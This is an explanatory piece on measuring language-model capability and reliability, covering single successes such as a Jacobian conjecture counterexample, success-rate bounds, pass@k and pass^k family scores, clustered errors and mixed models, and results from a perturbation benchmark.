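In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts.

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of n numbers into another list of n numbers using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches volume around a point. Where the determinant is not zero, nearby inputs have different outputs, so the map can be undone locally. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can also be undone globally. To refute it, one needs a map with such a determinant that sends two different inputs to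 the same output. The one found with Fable, in three dimensions, is

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),  y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),  2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this by hand. At the second point xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and the first component is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The same substitution gives zero for the other two components. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with the proof software Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

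In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao explained why luck is not a serious rival explanation. The map has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could be a polynomial of degree 18, and every coefficient except the constant one has to be zero. Tao counts 1,299 of these conditions, though the formula in his post gives 1,329. A general map of degree seven in three variables has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 for each of its three components. Tao judged it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would find such a map. UNIFORM, the program that picks every token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, has a one in 10⁵⁰⁰ chance of writing any particular formula of 100 tokens.

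Memorisation is also an implausible explanation, because the conjecture was open and no counterexample had been published. This one completion is therefore far stronger evidence than a correct answer to the pens problem, which a guesser gets right one time in four. However, Ramos and colleagues report that the announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map, so the success belongs to the model together with the people who chose and framed the problem. We also can't tell from the completion how many attempts came before it.

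The reliability of the check matters as much as the improbability of the success. Suppose a referee accepts a fraction f of faulty proofs, and a model that cannot prove theorems always submits something that looks like a proof. The referee will accept that model's work with probability f, so an acceptance can multiply the odds that a model is capable by at most 1/f. If the referee accepts one faulty proof in twenty, the odds rise by a factor of at most 20, however hard the theorem is. The limit is much higher for the Jacobian counterexample because anyone can repeat the check and the chance of error is tiny.

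### How many problems did the model try?

In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which reports an unreleased model's new results on ten problems. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem but had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. The ten results show that the model can sometimes do such work. But if one attempt in ten succeeds, each result costs about $20,000 including the failed attempts, and if one in a thousand does, it costs about $2 million.

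In October OpenAI announced a much larger set of results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and this time it gave the number of problems tried. The model received about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI sorted its results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is a rate of about 9 per cent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 per cent of the 372 are full solutions and another 27 per cent settle special cases. Counting only full solutions, the rate is about 6 per cent. A reader who had seen only the 45 per cent OpenAI quoted in an earlier announcement would have expected far more.

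Nine per cent is an extraordinary result on open research problems, but it would be misleading to infer from any one solution that the model can solve open problems in general. The best estimate is that the model has about a 90% chance of making no publishable progress on another problem from the same list.

The overall rate does not show whether the model would solve the same problems again. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI obtained most of the results with a single prompt to a single AI agent. Suppose the model made one attempt at each problem. Perhaps every problem had a 9.3 per cent chance of success. A second pass through the list would then yield about 372 results again, but only about 35 would be for problems solved the first time, and after twenty passes the model would have solved about 86 per cent of the list. Or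 perhaps the model succeeds every time on 372 of the problems and never on the others, and further passes would add nothing. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and only repeated attempts at the same problems can show where.

The research group Epoch AI reports both kinds of figure for the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark. In its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, from early 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems in one run, or 31 per cent, though current models score far higher. Epoch AI also counted 17 problems, or 35 per cent, that at least one model had ever solved. The run added four problems to that list but missed two of the thirteen already on it. The larger count shows how many problems some model has managed to solve, while the smaller one is closer to what a user could expect from GPT-5.2 Pro on one try.

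### The threshold depends on the use

Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in a thousand independent attempts. A company that wants to automate the task has no use for it. If the task is harmful, the same rate could be alarming, because someone can make many attempts. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance of success on each. With p at 0.001, it reaches 95 per cent at about 3,000 attempts. For such a capability an average score of 0.1 per cent is no reassurance, and one verified success may be reason enough to act.

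The level of concern should also depend on whether the person can recognise a success. If Maisy has a list of 3,000 combinations and one of them is right, she can open the safe given enough time, because she can try each one and see whether the lock opens. If the model produces 3,000 plausible designs and each takes a month to test in a laboratory, a single good design is much less useful. An easy check largely turns the weak kind of ability into the strong kind. This applies to beneficial uses too. A success rate of 9 per cent is valuable in mathematics partly because software can check many of the proofs. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. They also note that OpenAI withdrew three proofs and had to repair 14 others.

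One success is not enough for a tool that must work every time, which needs evidence that it almost never fails. If it handles each request correctly with probability 0.99, it will get through 100 independent requests without an error only about 37 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of no errors, it needs to be right about 99.95 per cent of the time on each request. The average also doesn't show which requests fail. Two tools may have the same score even though one fails at random on 1 per cent of requests and the other always fails on one kind of request that makes up 1 per cent of the total. If the user notices the error, trying again usually works with the first tool but never with the second.

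The number of successes needed depends on how reliable the model is claimed to be. If an evaluator decides in advance to run one trial and the model succeeds, the result rules out success rates below 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To support a claim of 95 per cent reliability with the same confidence, the model needs 59 successes in 59 independent trials, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For 99 per cent reliability, it needs 299 out of 299. If someone reports a single success without saying how many trials there were, the only safe conclusion is that the success rate is above zero.

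### Claims of inability

On the weak reading, a model "can" do something if it does it in at least one situation, and "cannot" if there is no such situation. One success therefore refutes a claim of inability. No number of failures can prove such a claim, but failures can put an upper limit on how often the model succeeds.

If the chance of success on each trial is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest success rate that the failures leave reasonably open:

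p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. After 300 failures the bound is 1 per cent, meaning that if the true success rate were 1 per cent or more, a run of 300 failures would happen at most about one time in twenty. The approximation is poor for very small samples. After ten failures it gives 30 per cent, while the exact formula gives 26 per cent.

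The bound applies only to what the evaluator sampled, so 300 completions of one prompt bound the success rate on that prompt alone. Three hundred different prompts, drawn at random from some population and run once each, bound the average rate over that population. Even if that average is below 1 per cent, a few prompts may still work every time. If one prompt in 200 always succeeds and the others never do, a random sample of 300 has a 22 per cent chance of including none that work.

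The trials must also be independent. An evaluator who runs 30 prompts ten times each has 300 completions, but if each prompt either always works or never does, the repeats add nothing, so the effective sample is 30 and the bound is nearly 10 per cent. Refusals also reduce the sample, because they are not attempts. If the model refuses 280 of 300 requests and fails at the other 20, the bound on its success rate when it attempts the task is about 14 per cent.

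Even a large and varied sample covers only the conditions tested. The model may succeed with more time, better tools or an expert who breaks the problem into steps. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's October results each took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use in computing effort. An evaluator who had stopped each attempt after a few minutes might have recorded almost only failures and concluded that the model could not solve the problems.

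Boylan points out that "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I might" sounds incoherent. Readers will therefore take "the model cannot do this" to mean that it won't. But 300 failures in testing only bound the success rate below about 1 per cent, so the model could still succeed as many as 10,000 times if it receives a million similar requests. An evaluator can avoid the false impression by reporting that the model had no successes in 300 attempts with the prompts, tools and time limits tested, which puts its success rate below about 1 per cent under those conditions.

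## How is success across a family scored?

An evaluator who samples several completions of each prompt in a family gets a grid of right and wrong answers. How to score the grid depends on whether the evaluator wants to claim that the model sometimes succeeds, usually succeeds or never fails. The same grid can score 100 per cent on one measure and less than 10 per cent on another.

### The scores and the claims they support

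Suppose a family has V prompts and the evaluator takes n completions of each prompt, c of which are correct (c₁ for the first prompt, c₂ for the second, and so on). C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, so C(6, 4) is 15. Π is the product over all the prompts in the family.

| Score | Formula | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original | c₁ / n | The model solves the item this often in its original form |
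| Mean over variants | (c₁ + … + c_V) / (V·n) | It solves a randomly chosen version this often |
| Success on at least one | 1 if any version is right, else 0 | Some version draws a right answer from it |
| Success on all | 1 if every version is right, else 0 | It copes with every version tested |
| pass@k | 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) | At least one of k tries at one prompt succeeds |
| pass^k | C(c, k) / C(n, k) | All k tries at one prompt succeed |
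| Family pass@k | 1 − Π C(n − c_v, k) / C(n, k) | At least one of k tries at each of V prompts succeeds |
| Family pass^k | Π C(c_v, k) / C(n, k) | All k tries at all V prompts succeed |

Evaluators compute each score for every item or family and then report the average.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, apply the first four scores to paraphrases, with one completion per wording. They call success on at least one wording the model's "maximum capability" and success on all of them its "reliable capability". The first label overstates capability when guessing is easy, because someone who guesses among four options will get at least one of ten paraphrases right 94 per cent of the time. Faghih and colleagues use open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is much less likely. They also report a majority vote, which grades the most common result across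 the wordings. That score suits a system that rewords each question several times and keeps the most common answer.

Programmers were early users of pass@k because they can test k candidate programs and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where an agent has to get the same request right every time.

The formulas in the table count combinations because the simpler method, raising the observed success rate c/n to the power k, is biased. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly half the time, so its true pass^2 is 0.25, and the evaluator takes two completions. Both are right a quarter of the time, which gives an estimate of 1, and exactly one is right half the time, which gives 0.25. The average estimate is 0.375, which is 50% too high. The counting formula gives 1 when both are right and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.25. Tironi, Maia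 Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, point out this upward bias in pass^k, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that the same shortcut makes pass@k too low. The counting formulas need at least k completions of each prompt.

The family forms come from Kelly and colleagues. Probabilities can be multiplied across prompts because the evaluator samples each prompt separately, which makes the outcomes independent once the prompts are fixed.

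### Four prompts with six completions each

Kelly and colleagues use families of four prompts, with six completions per prompt and k = 4. Suppose a model gets all six completions right on three prompts and four right on the other. Its mean is 22/24, or 91.7 per cent. Any four completions of the weakest prompt include at least two right ones, so family pass@4 is 100 per cent. For family pass^4, each perfect prompt contributes a factor of 1. The weakest contributes C(4, 4)/C(6, 4) = 1/15, because only one of the 15 ways to choose four completions avoids both errors, so the family scores about 6.7 per cent.

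Now suppose the two errors fall on different prompts, so the counts are 5, 5, 6 and 6. The mean is still 91.7 per cent and family pass@4 is still 100 per cent. Each prompt with an error contributes a factor of C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 1/3, so family pass^4 is 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

Family pass^4 is lower in the first case because one prompt that fails a third of the time reduces the chance of an unbroken run more than two prompts that each fail a sixth of the time. But the difference between 6.7 and 11 per cent is weak evidence about the model, because both figures rest on only two errors. If all 24 completions were equally likely to be wrong, two errors would fall on the same prompt about 22 per cent of the time (5/23). With six completions per prompt, a single prompt's pass^4 can only be 0, 1/15, 1/3 or 1, so the score for one family is very coarse. It becomes informative when the evaluator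 averages over many families.

That average also depends on how errors are spread across families. Two families average 56 per cent if one has counts of 5, 5, 6 and 6 and the other is perfect. If each family has one error instead, both score 1/3 and the average drops to 33 per cent, although the total number of errors is the same.

The 91.7 per cent figure is relevant to someone who will ask one question in unpredictable wording, and the 6.7 per cent figure to someone whose system fails unless all 16 answers are right.

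### Why larger families score lower

A model that is right 98 per cent of the time, independently on each completion, has a 92 per cent chance of getting four in a row right. The chance falls to 72 per cent for 16 completions (0.98¹⁶) and 45 per cent for 40, which is ten prompts with four completions each. The model is equally reliable throughout, so an evaluator can't compare all-or-nothing scores from families of different sizes. A score that requires success on only one version instead rises as the family grows.

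The problem can arise within a single benchmark. Faghih and colleagues discard any paraphrase that fails a check on its meaning, so some questions can end up with more paraphrases than others. One remedy is to score every family as if it had the same number of versions, s. The family's score is then the chance that s of its versions, picked at random, are all right. If a model answers each of the m versions once and gets c right, that chance is C(c, s)/C(m, s). A family with nine of ten versions right scores zero if all ten must be right, but 60 per cent when s is 4.

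All-or-nothing scores also mix consistency with average accuracy. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents in Southeast Asian languages, separates them by dividing pass^3 by pass@1. The ratio is 1 when the model either always or never succeeds at each task, so a model that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest gets a perfect ratio. The ratio therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

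### Comparing the score with independent failures

An observed family score is easier to interpret when compared with the score expected if failures were independent. Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the models Kelly and colleagues tested, gets 95.6 per cent of completions right. If each completion independently had that chance of being right, family pass^4 would be 0.956¹⁶, or about 49 per cent. The observed score is 80.5 per cent, so the model's errors must be concentrated in some families.

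Failures could cluster on particular prompts or on whole families. To test this, Kelly and colleagues start from the average pass^4 of single prompts, which is 93.8 per cent and already reflects any tendency to fail the same prompt repeatedly. If failures on the four prompts of a family were unrelated, family pass^4 would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4 per cent. If the prompts in a family always passed or failed together, it would be 93.8 per cent. The observed 80.5 per cent is much nearer to the lower figure. The model tends to fail the same prompt repeatedly, but failing one prompt only weakly predicts failing the others in its family.

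This pattern is evidence that the model has the skill a family tests, because a missing skill should cause failures throughout the family. But Kelly and colleagues may have exaggerated the pattern by keeping a variant only if at least one model on a trial panel had failed it, which favours prompts that are hard for reasons specific to them.

### Why fifty variants are not fifty items

Results vary because some items are harder than others, because some variants of an item are harder than others, and because completions of one prompt differ. The data are *nested*, meaning that completions belong to variants and variants belong to items. If N items have V variants each and every variant has R completions, the variance of the mean score is

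variance = σ²(items)/N + σ²(variants)/(N·V) + σ²(completions)/(N·V·R)

Here each item has its own variants, whereas in Messing's formula the wordings were templates that the evaluator applied to every item. More variants reduce the second and third terms, but only more items reduce the first. If an item is about percentages and the model can't handle percentages, it will probably fail most of the 50 variants, and the evaluator will learn little more from all 50 than from one.

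The *within-item correlation*, ρ, measures how strongly the results on two variants of the same item go together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With one completion per variant, the answers carry as much information about the mean as this number of independent items:

effective sample size = N·V / (1 + (V − 1)·ρ)

*GYROval* (2026) traces the denominator to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who called it the design effect. Pollsters face the same problem when they interview several people in each household.

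Suppose a benchmark has 100 items with 50 variants each, and ρ is 0.5. The denominator is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 5,000 answers provide as much information as about 196 independent ones. If the model scores 80 per cent, an evaluator who treats the answers as independent will report a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±1.1 points, when the correct margin is about ±5.6. Five variants per item would give an effective sample of 167, and no number of variants could raise it above 200, so after the first few variants the evaluator would do better to write new items.

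Real correlations vary a good deal. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which correct for the nesting without assuming a single value of ρ:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (naive) + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the total number of answers, s̄ is the mean mark, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different answers to the same item. If a model tends to get both answers in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied the correction to MGSM, which poses each of 250 school maths problems in ten languages, making 250 families of translations. The standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between answers to the same problem and an effective sample of about 700 instead of 2,500. On DROP, a reading test where many questions share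 a passage, the standard error tripled.

The correction needs a fair number of items. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as a standard minimum, so 20 items with 250 variants each would be a poor design even with the right formula.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) split the variance in a similar way to measure how sensitive models are to small changes such as typing errors and paraphrases. They calculate the share of the variance in a model's marks that comes from differences between versions of the same item, which should all have the same answer. The share was about half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. They took only one completion per version, so the share includes ordinary sampling noise, and they treat it as an upper limit on the effect of the changes.

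The share can also mislead when models differ in accuracy. Suppose a model always gets 80 of 100 items right and gets the other 20 right on half of their versions. Its accuracy is 90 per cent, its total variance is 0.09 and its variance within items is 0.05, so the share is 56 per cent. A second model has the same 20 unstable items but always fails 30 of the others. Its accuracy is 60 per cent and its total variance is 0.24, so the share is 21 per cent. The more accurate model looks far more brittle, although both are inconsistent on the same number of items. The variance within items is 0.05 for both, so it is the better figure for comparing them.

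### Repeated completions and the two populations

The correct margin of error depends on whether the claim is about the tested items or about similar new ones. Zhou, Wen and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, under each of two prompts (*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, 2026). Pooling the 495 runs for one model and prompt as if they were independent would give an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. The same interval would be about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about those 99 problems alone, because pooling treats stable differences in difficulty between problems as noise.

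On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 per cent of the problems. Running each problem more times could therefore do little to narrow the interval for new problems. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed it by only 14 per cent for the median model. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0.3 for most models, and expect repeated runs to help more at higher temperatures or on problems of medium difficulty.

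Repetition is much more useful for comparing two models. When both answer the same questions, hard questions lower both scores, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels out of the difference. Wang found that most of the remaining variation is usually sampling noise, which repeated completions reduce. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracy near 50 per cent must differ by about 11 points before an ordinary comparison can tell them apart. Matching the results question by question and averaging over many completions reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

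### Mixed models

An evaluator often wants to know whether altering the items changed a model's accuracy, and by how much. A *mixed model*, which is a statistical model and not a language model, can answer this while allowing for the nesting. Its simplest form is

log-odds of a right answer = b₀ + b₁ · (1 if the item is altered, 0 if original) + u(item)

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a right answer to the chance of a wrong one. The evaluator wants to estimate the coefficient b₁, which is the effect of alteration. The last term, u, is a *random effect* that gives each item its own level of difficulty. These levels are assumed to follow a bell-shaped distribution whose width is estimated from the data.

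If b₁ is −0.5, altering an item multiplies the odds of success by about 0.61. If the language model originally got an item right 90 per cent of the time, its success rate drops to about 85 per cent, while an original rate of 50 per cent drops to about 38. The same coefficient therefore corresponds to different losses in percentage points for easy and hard items.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) fits this model to GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with 50 renumbered variants of each of 100 school maths problems. It connects the random effect to what the psychologist Herbert Clark, in 1973, called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers would test people on a few dozen words and draw conclusions about the whole language, without allowing for the chance that a different few dozen would have given different results. Leaving u out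 of the equation makes the same mistake with benchmark items.

Długosz and colleagues measured the uncertainty in b₁ by refitting the model up to 2,000 times. For each refit, they drew items at random with replacement and kept each item together with all its variants. Drawing single answers would have broken up the families and made the result look more certain than it was. They also fitted a version of the model with a term for the size of the numbers in each question, to separate the effect of harder arithmetic from the effect of an unfamiliar question.

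An evaluator with several completions per variant can add a random effect for each variant. The simple form assumes that alteration shifts the log-odds of success equally for every item. If alteration might lower success much more on some items than on others, b₁ can vary by item too.

### Which variants should count most?

The mean over variants gives every variant the same weight, so it depends on which variants the evaluator wrote. Suppose a model is right 95 per cent of the time on questions without typing errors and 60 per cent of the time on questions with many. A family with one variant of each kind gives a mean of 77.5 per cent, and adding three more variants with errors lowers it to 67 per cent, although the model has not changed.

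If the claim is about how the model will perform in use, evaluators should weight each version by how often people will write something like it. If one question in ten contains such errors, the expected accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 per cent. Evaluators rarely know these proportions. A company could estimate them from its users' past requests, but public benchmark writers usually have no such record, and many choose prompts for their difficulty. Kelly and colleagues warn that their prompts are not a uniform sample of everyday queries. Without good weights, an evaluator can report the 95 and the 60 separately and let readers apply their own.

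Separate figures are also better when variants test different things. Messing allows averaging over prompt variants only if the task, item content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method stay the same. An average over paraphrases and variants that change the rules would not describe performance on either kind.

For some uses, the worst version matters most. Romanou and colleagues cite a 2024 argument by Bowen Cao and colleagues that a model's worst result across equivalent prompts is a lower bound on its capability and more informative than the average. The bound covers only the prompts tested, since the model may do worse on others. The worst result can be calculated by template or by item. Suppose a model answers ten items under each of ten prompt templates and fails exactly one item per template, a different one each time. Its worst template score is 90 per cent, but it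 answers no item correctly under all ten templates, so its score is zero if success requires all ten. The 90 per cent is relevant to a developer who will settle on one template without knowing which is best, and the zero to a service whose users all write in their own way.

Because of chance, the lowest of many scores tends to be too low, just as the highest tends to be too high. If 20 templates all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent and the evaluator tests each on its own sample of 100 questions, the lowest score will be about 72 or 73 per cent on average. As with a winning prompt, the evaluator can correct for this by rerunning the worst template on new questions. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, reports each model's best result over its prompts alongside the average. The best result is a reasonable measure for a developer who can choose the prompt.

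### Estimating many prompts on a small budget

Testing every combination of 100 templates and 1,000 questions takes at least 100,000 completions. PromptEval, a method that Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues published in 2024, runs only some of the combinations. It fits a statistical model in which success depends on how well the template works and how hard the question is, then uses the model to predict the results of the rest. It then estimates how accuracy is distributed across all the templates, including the accuracy of the best, worst and typical ones.

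Tironi, Maia Polo and colleagues offer a simpler successor to PromptEval. They count the successes for each template and describe the spread of true success rates with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, or with a mixture of up to four such curves. With 300 observed combinations from MMLU, the large multiple-choice exam, their estimate of the spread was off by 3.7 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a method similar to PromptEval's. A version of that method that also used information about the text of the prompts was more accurate than the Beta method on one of the three benchmarks, and on MMLU with a larger budget. The Beta method doesn't account for some questions being hard under every template, so a template that happens to be tested on easy questions will look better than it is.

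Picking the best template takes more data than describing the spread of scores. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changes from one evaluation to the next when budgets are small. It recommends ranking prompts by a lower confidence bound, which is the score minus a margin for uncertainty, so that a prompt does not rank first just because it scored well on very few questions.

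The evaluator must also divide the budget between new items and repeated completions. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of completions per item:

R = √[ (variance within items / variance between items) × (cost of an item / cost of a completion) ]

On their programming problems, sampling more than one completion per problem becomes worthwhile when a new problem, with a reliable way to check the answer, costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a completion. Five completions per problem are best when a new problem costs about 88 times as much. They suggest a pilot with two or three completions per problem to estimate the variances. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) develops a more general method for dividing a fixed budget, including for designs that leave some tasks untested.

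Small budgets are a particular problem for pass^k because the counting formula only works when k is no larger than the number of completions. Raising the average accuracy to the kth power can give a much lower figure than the true pass^k. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the average is 50 per cent. Its fourth power is about 6 per cent, but the true pass^4 is 20 per cent, because tasks on which the model is nearly perfect contribute most of the runs of four successes. Tironi and colleagues use their Beta curves to account for this spread. With ten completions per task, they estimated pass^60 with an average error of 4.9 points, compared with 12 points for raising each observed rate to the sixtieth power. They still recommend the counting formula whenever there are at least k completions.

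A failure that happens one time in 100 usually won't appear in ten completions. The shape of the curve fitted to all the tasks together determines whether the estimate of pass^60 accounts for such failures.

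## How do models fare when only the wording or small details change?

On *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of tasks that most people can do in a minute or two, the strongest current models get 96 to 98 per cent of their answers right, but they do noticeably worse when they have to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues released this Google DeepMind benchmark in November 2026, so its results cover most of the leading models now in use.

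### Where the families came from

Kelly and colleagues began with model mistakes that people had posted on social media after new releases. They sorted these and similar examples into 23 elementary skills, such as counting objects, tracking something through a series of moves and putting a list in order. Then they wrote new prompts for each skill. To become the seed of a family, a prompt had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and failing it had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts.

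The researchers wrote four variants of each seed and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. That gave 315 families of five. Four people attempted each seed without a calculator or the internet, and the researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four had solved the seed. An audit then removed 115 more, nearly half of those that remained, for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and variants that had changed the task. After cutting one variant from each remaining family, the researchers had 136 families of four, 79 of which include images.

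One published family shows how much the variants can differ. Each prompt comes with a picture of coloured lettering. The seed prompt is "What color is the second letter in every word?" The other three cover the third letter of each word, every vowel in a phrase, and the second consonant of every word. All four require the model to pick out letters and name their colours, but the last two also require it to tell vowels from consonants.

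### Right on average, wrong somewhere

The researchers ran 18 models without tools and took six completions per prompt. The table gives results, as percentages, for eight of the models at their highest reasoning setting. The last two columns are family pass@4 and family pass^4, both calculated by drawing four completions of each of the four prompts.

| Model | Single completions right | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
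|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 100 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 100 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 100 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 100 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 100 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 100 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 98.8 | 18.6 |

The top five average 85.8 per cent in the last column. Their margins of error are between 4 and 6 points, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. Small differences in single answers become large over 16 answers. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and 29.4 points behind in the last. Refusals explain a little of that gap. Opus 5.5 refused 1.6 per cent of the time, and would have scored 67.4 per cent if the researchers had counted those refusals as correct.

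The near-perfect scores in this column are easy to get, because even a guesser would usually get at least one of 16 answers right. The models did better than that. In nearly every family, they got at least one prompt right at least three times out of six. But one easy prompt per family is enough for a perfect score, so the column doesn't show that a model can do all four prompts.

### What more reasoning fixes

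Developers let users set how much a model reasons before it answers. Raising this setting from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 from 63.1 to 80.5 per cent, and going from low to maximum increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 35.3 to 67.6 per cent. Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing. However, the two Gemini models reason by very different amounts at their low settings, with Neon producing about 790 tokens of reasoning per prompt and Carbon only 29.

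Raising GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting increased the chance that four completions of one prompt were all correct from 90.7 to 97.5 per cent. The chance that at least one of the four was correct was 97.9 per cent at both settings. The extra reasoning therefore removed nearly all the occasional mistakes, but the model still almost never got about 2 per cent of the prompts (11 of 544) right. These prompts account for most of its failures at the highest setting. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the lost family score to prompts that a model failed six times out of six, and the other half to prompts that it sometimes got right.

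Reasoning helped much less with pictures. When Carbon went from low to high effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on vision tasks. Images appear in 58 per cent of the prompts, but an AI judge attributed 73 per cent of all wrong answers to errors of visual perception, and a second judge attributed 72 per cent. Most of these errors were misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. Many were near misses, such as a count off by one.

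On the 315 original seeds, people were most accurate on vision (84 per cent) and least accurate on the mathematical tasks (76 per cent). The models showed the opposite pattern, getting 98 per cent of the mathematical seeds right in the final benchmark and 83 per cent of the vision seeds. Two variants that look equally hard to a person may therefore not be equally hard for a model.

### Is the skill unreliable, or do the prompts differ?

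A model that lacked a skill should fail all four prompts in the family, but this rarely happens. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 per cent of the families with any failure had failures on only one prompt, and the model answered the other three correctly all six times. This is weaker evidence against a missing skill than it looks, because when failures are rare, most families with a failure will have only one failed prompt, whatever the cause. If each prompt independently had a one in ten chance of getting at least one wrong answer, about 85 per cent of the families with a failure would have failures on exactly one prompt.

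The comparison with independent failures is a better guide. As with Gemini 4 Carbon, failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing others in the same family for all 12 models. Their family pass^4 was just 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than it would have been if failures were independent, and the correlation within families was between 0.09 and 0.20. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks because they lack the skill, and that they instead apply it inconsistently.

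However, different models tend to fail the same prompt, which counts against that reading. In families where at least three models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61 per cent of the failed completions on average, compared with 43 per cent if each model had failed a random prompt in the family. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed 78 of 108 completions on that variant and 11 of 324 on the other three. If the models had the skill and only slipped occasionally, they should slip on different prompts. When nearly all of them fail the same one, it probably requires something that the other prompts in the family don't.

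The extra demand may or may not be part of the skill being tested. A variant might need a further step of reasoning, in which case the family covers two capabilities and the models have only one. Or its picture might contain an awkward overlap that has little to do with spatial reasoning, and models with similar training might share a weakness there. Human scores would help separate these cases, but people attempted only the seeds. An evaluator could learn more by editing the prompt that models fail, one feature at a time. If rewording only the question lets models succeed, the original wording caused the failure.

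Both explanations probably hold, for different models. Weaker models, and strong ones at low effort, often get the same prompt right on one run and wrong on the next. GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting gets the same result from run to run on nearly every prompt, including the few it gets wrong. A success rate of 98 per cent wrongly suggests that any prompt might fail, so a claim about its capability should list the exceptions, if anyone can work out what they have in common.

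### When the question stays the same

The variants in *Humanity's First Exam* often change the answer as well as the wording, so they can't isolate the effect of wording. Faghih and colleagues used only paraphrases of questions from two tests of factual knowledge, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two of mathematics, GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question several times, and the researchers discarded any version that was too close to the original or failed either of two automatic checks on its meaning. They gave every version to 13 models with sampling randomness turned off. The models include GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, all well behind the current leaders, so the sizes of the effects are weak evidence about today's best systems.

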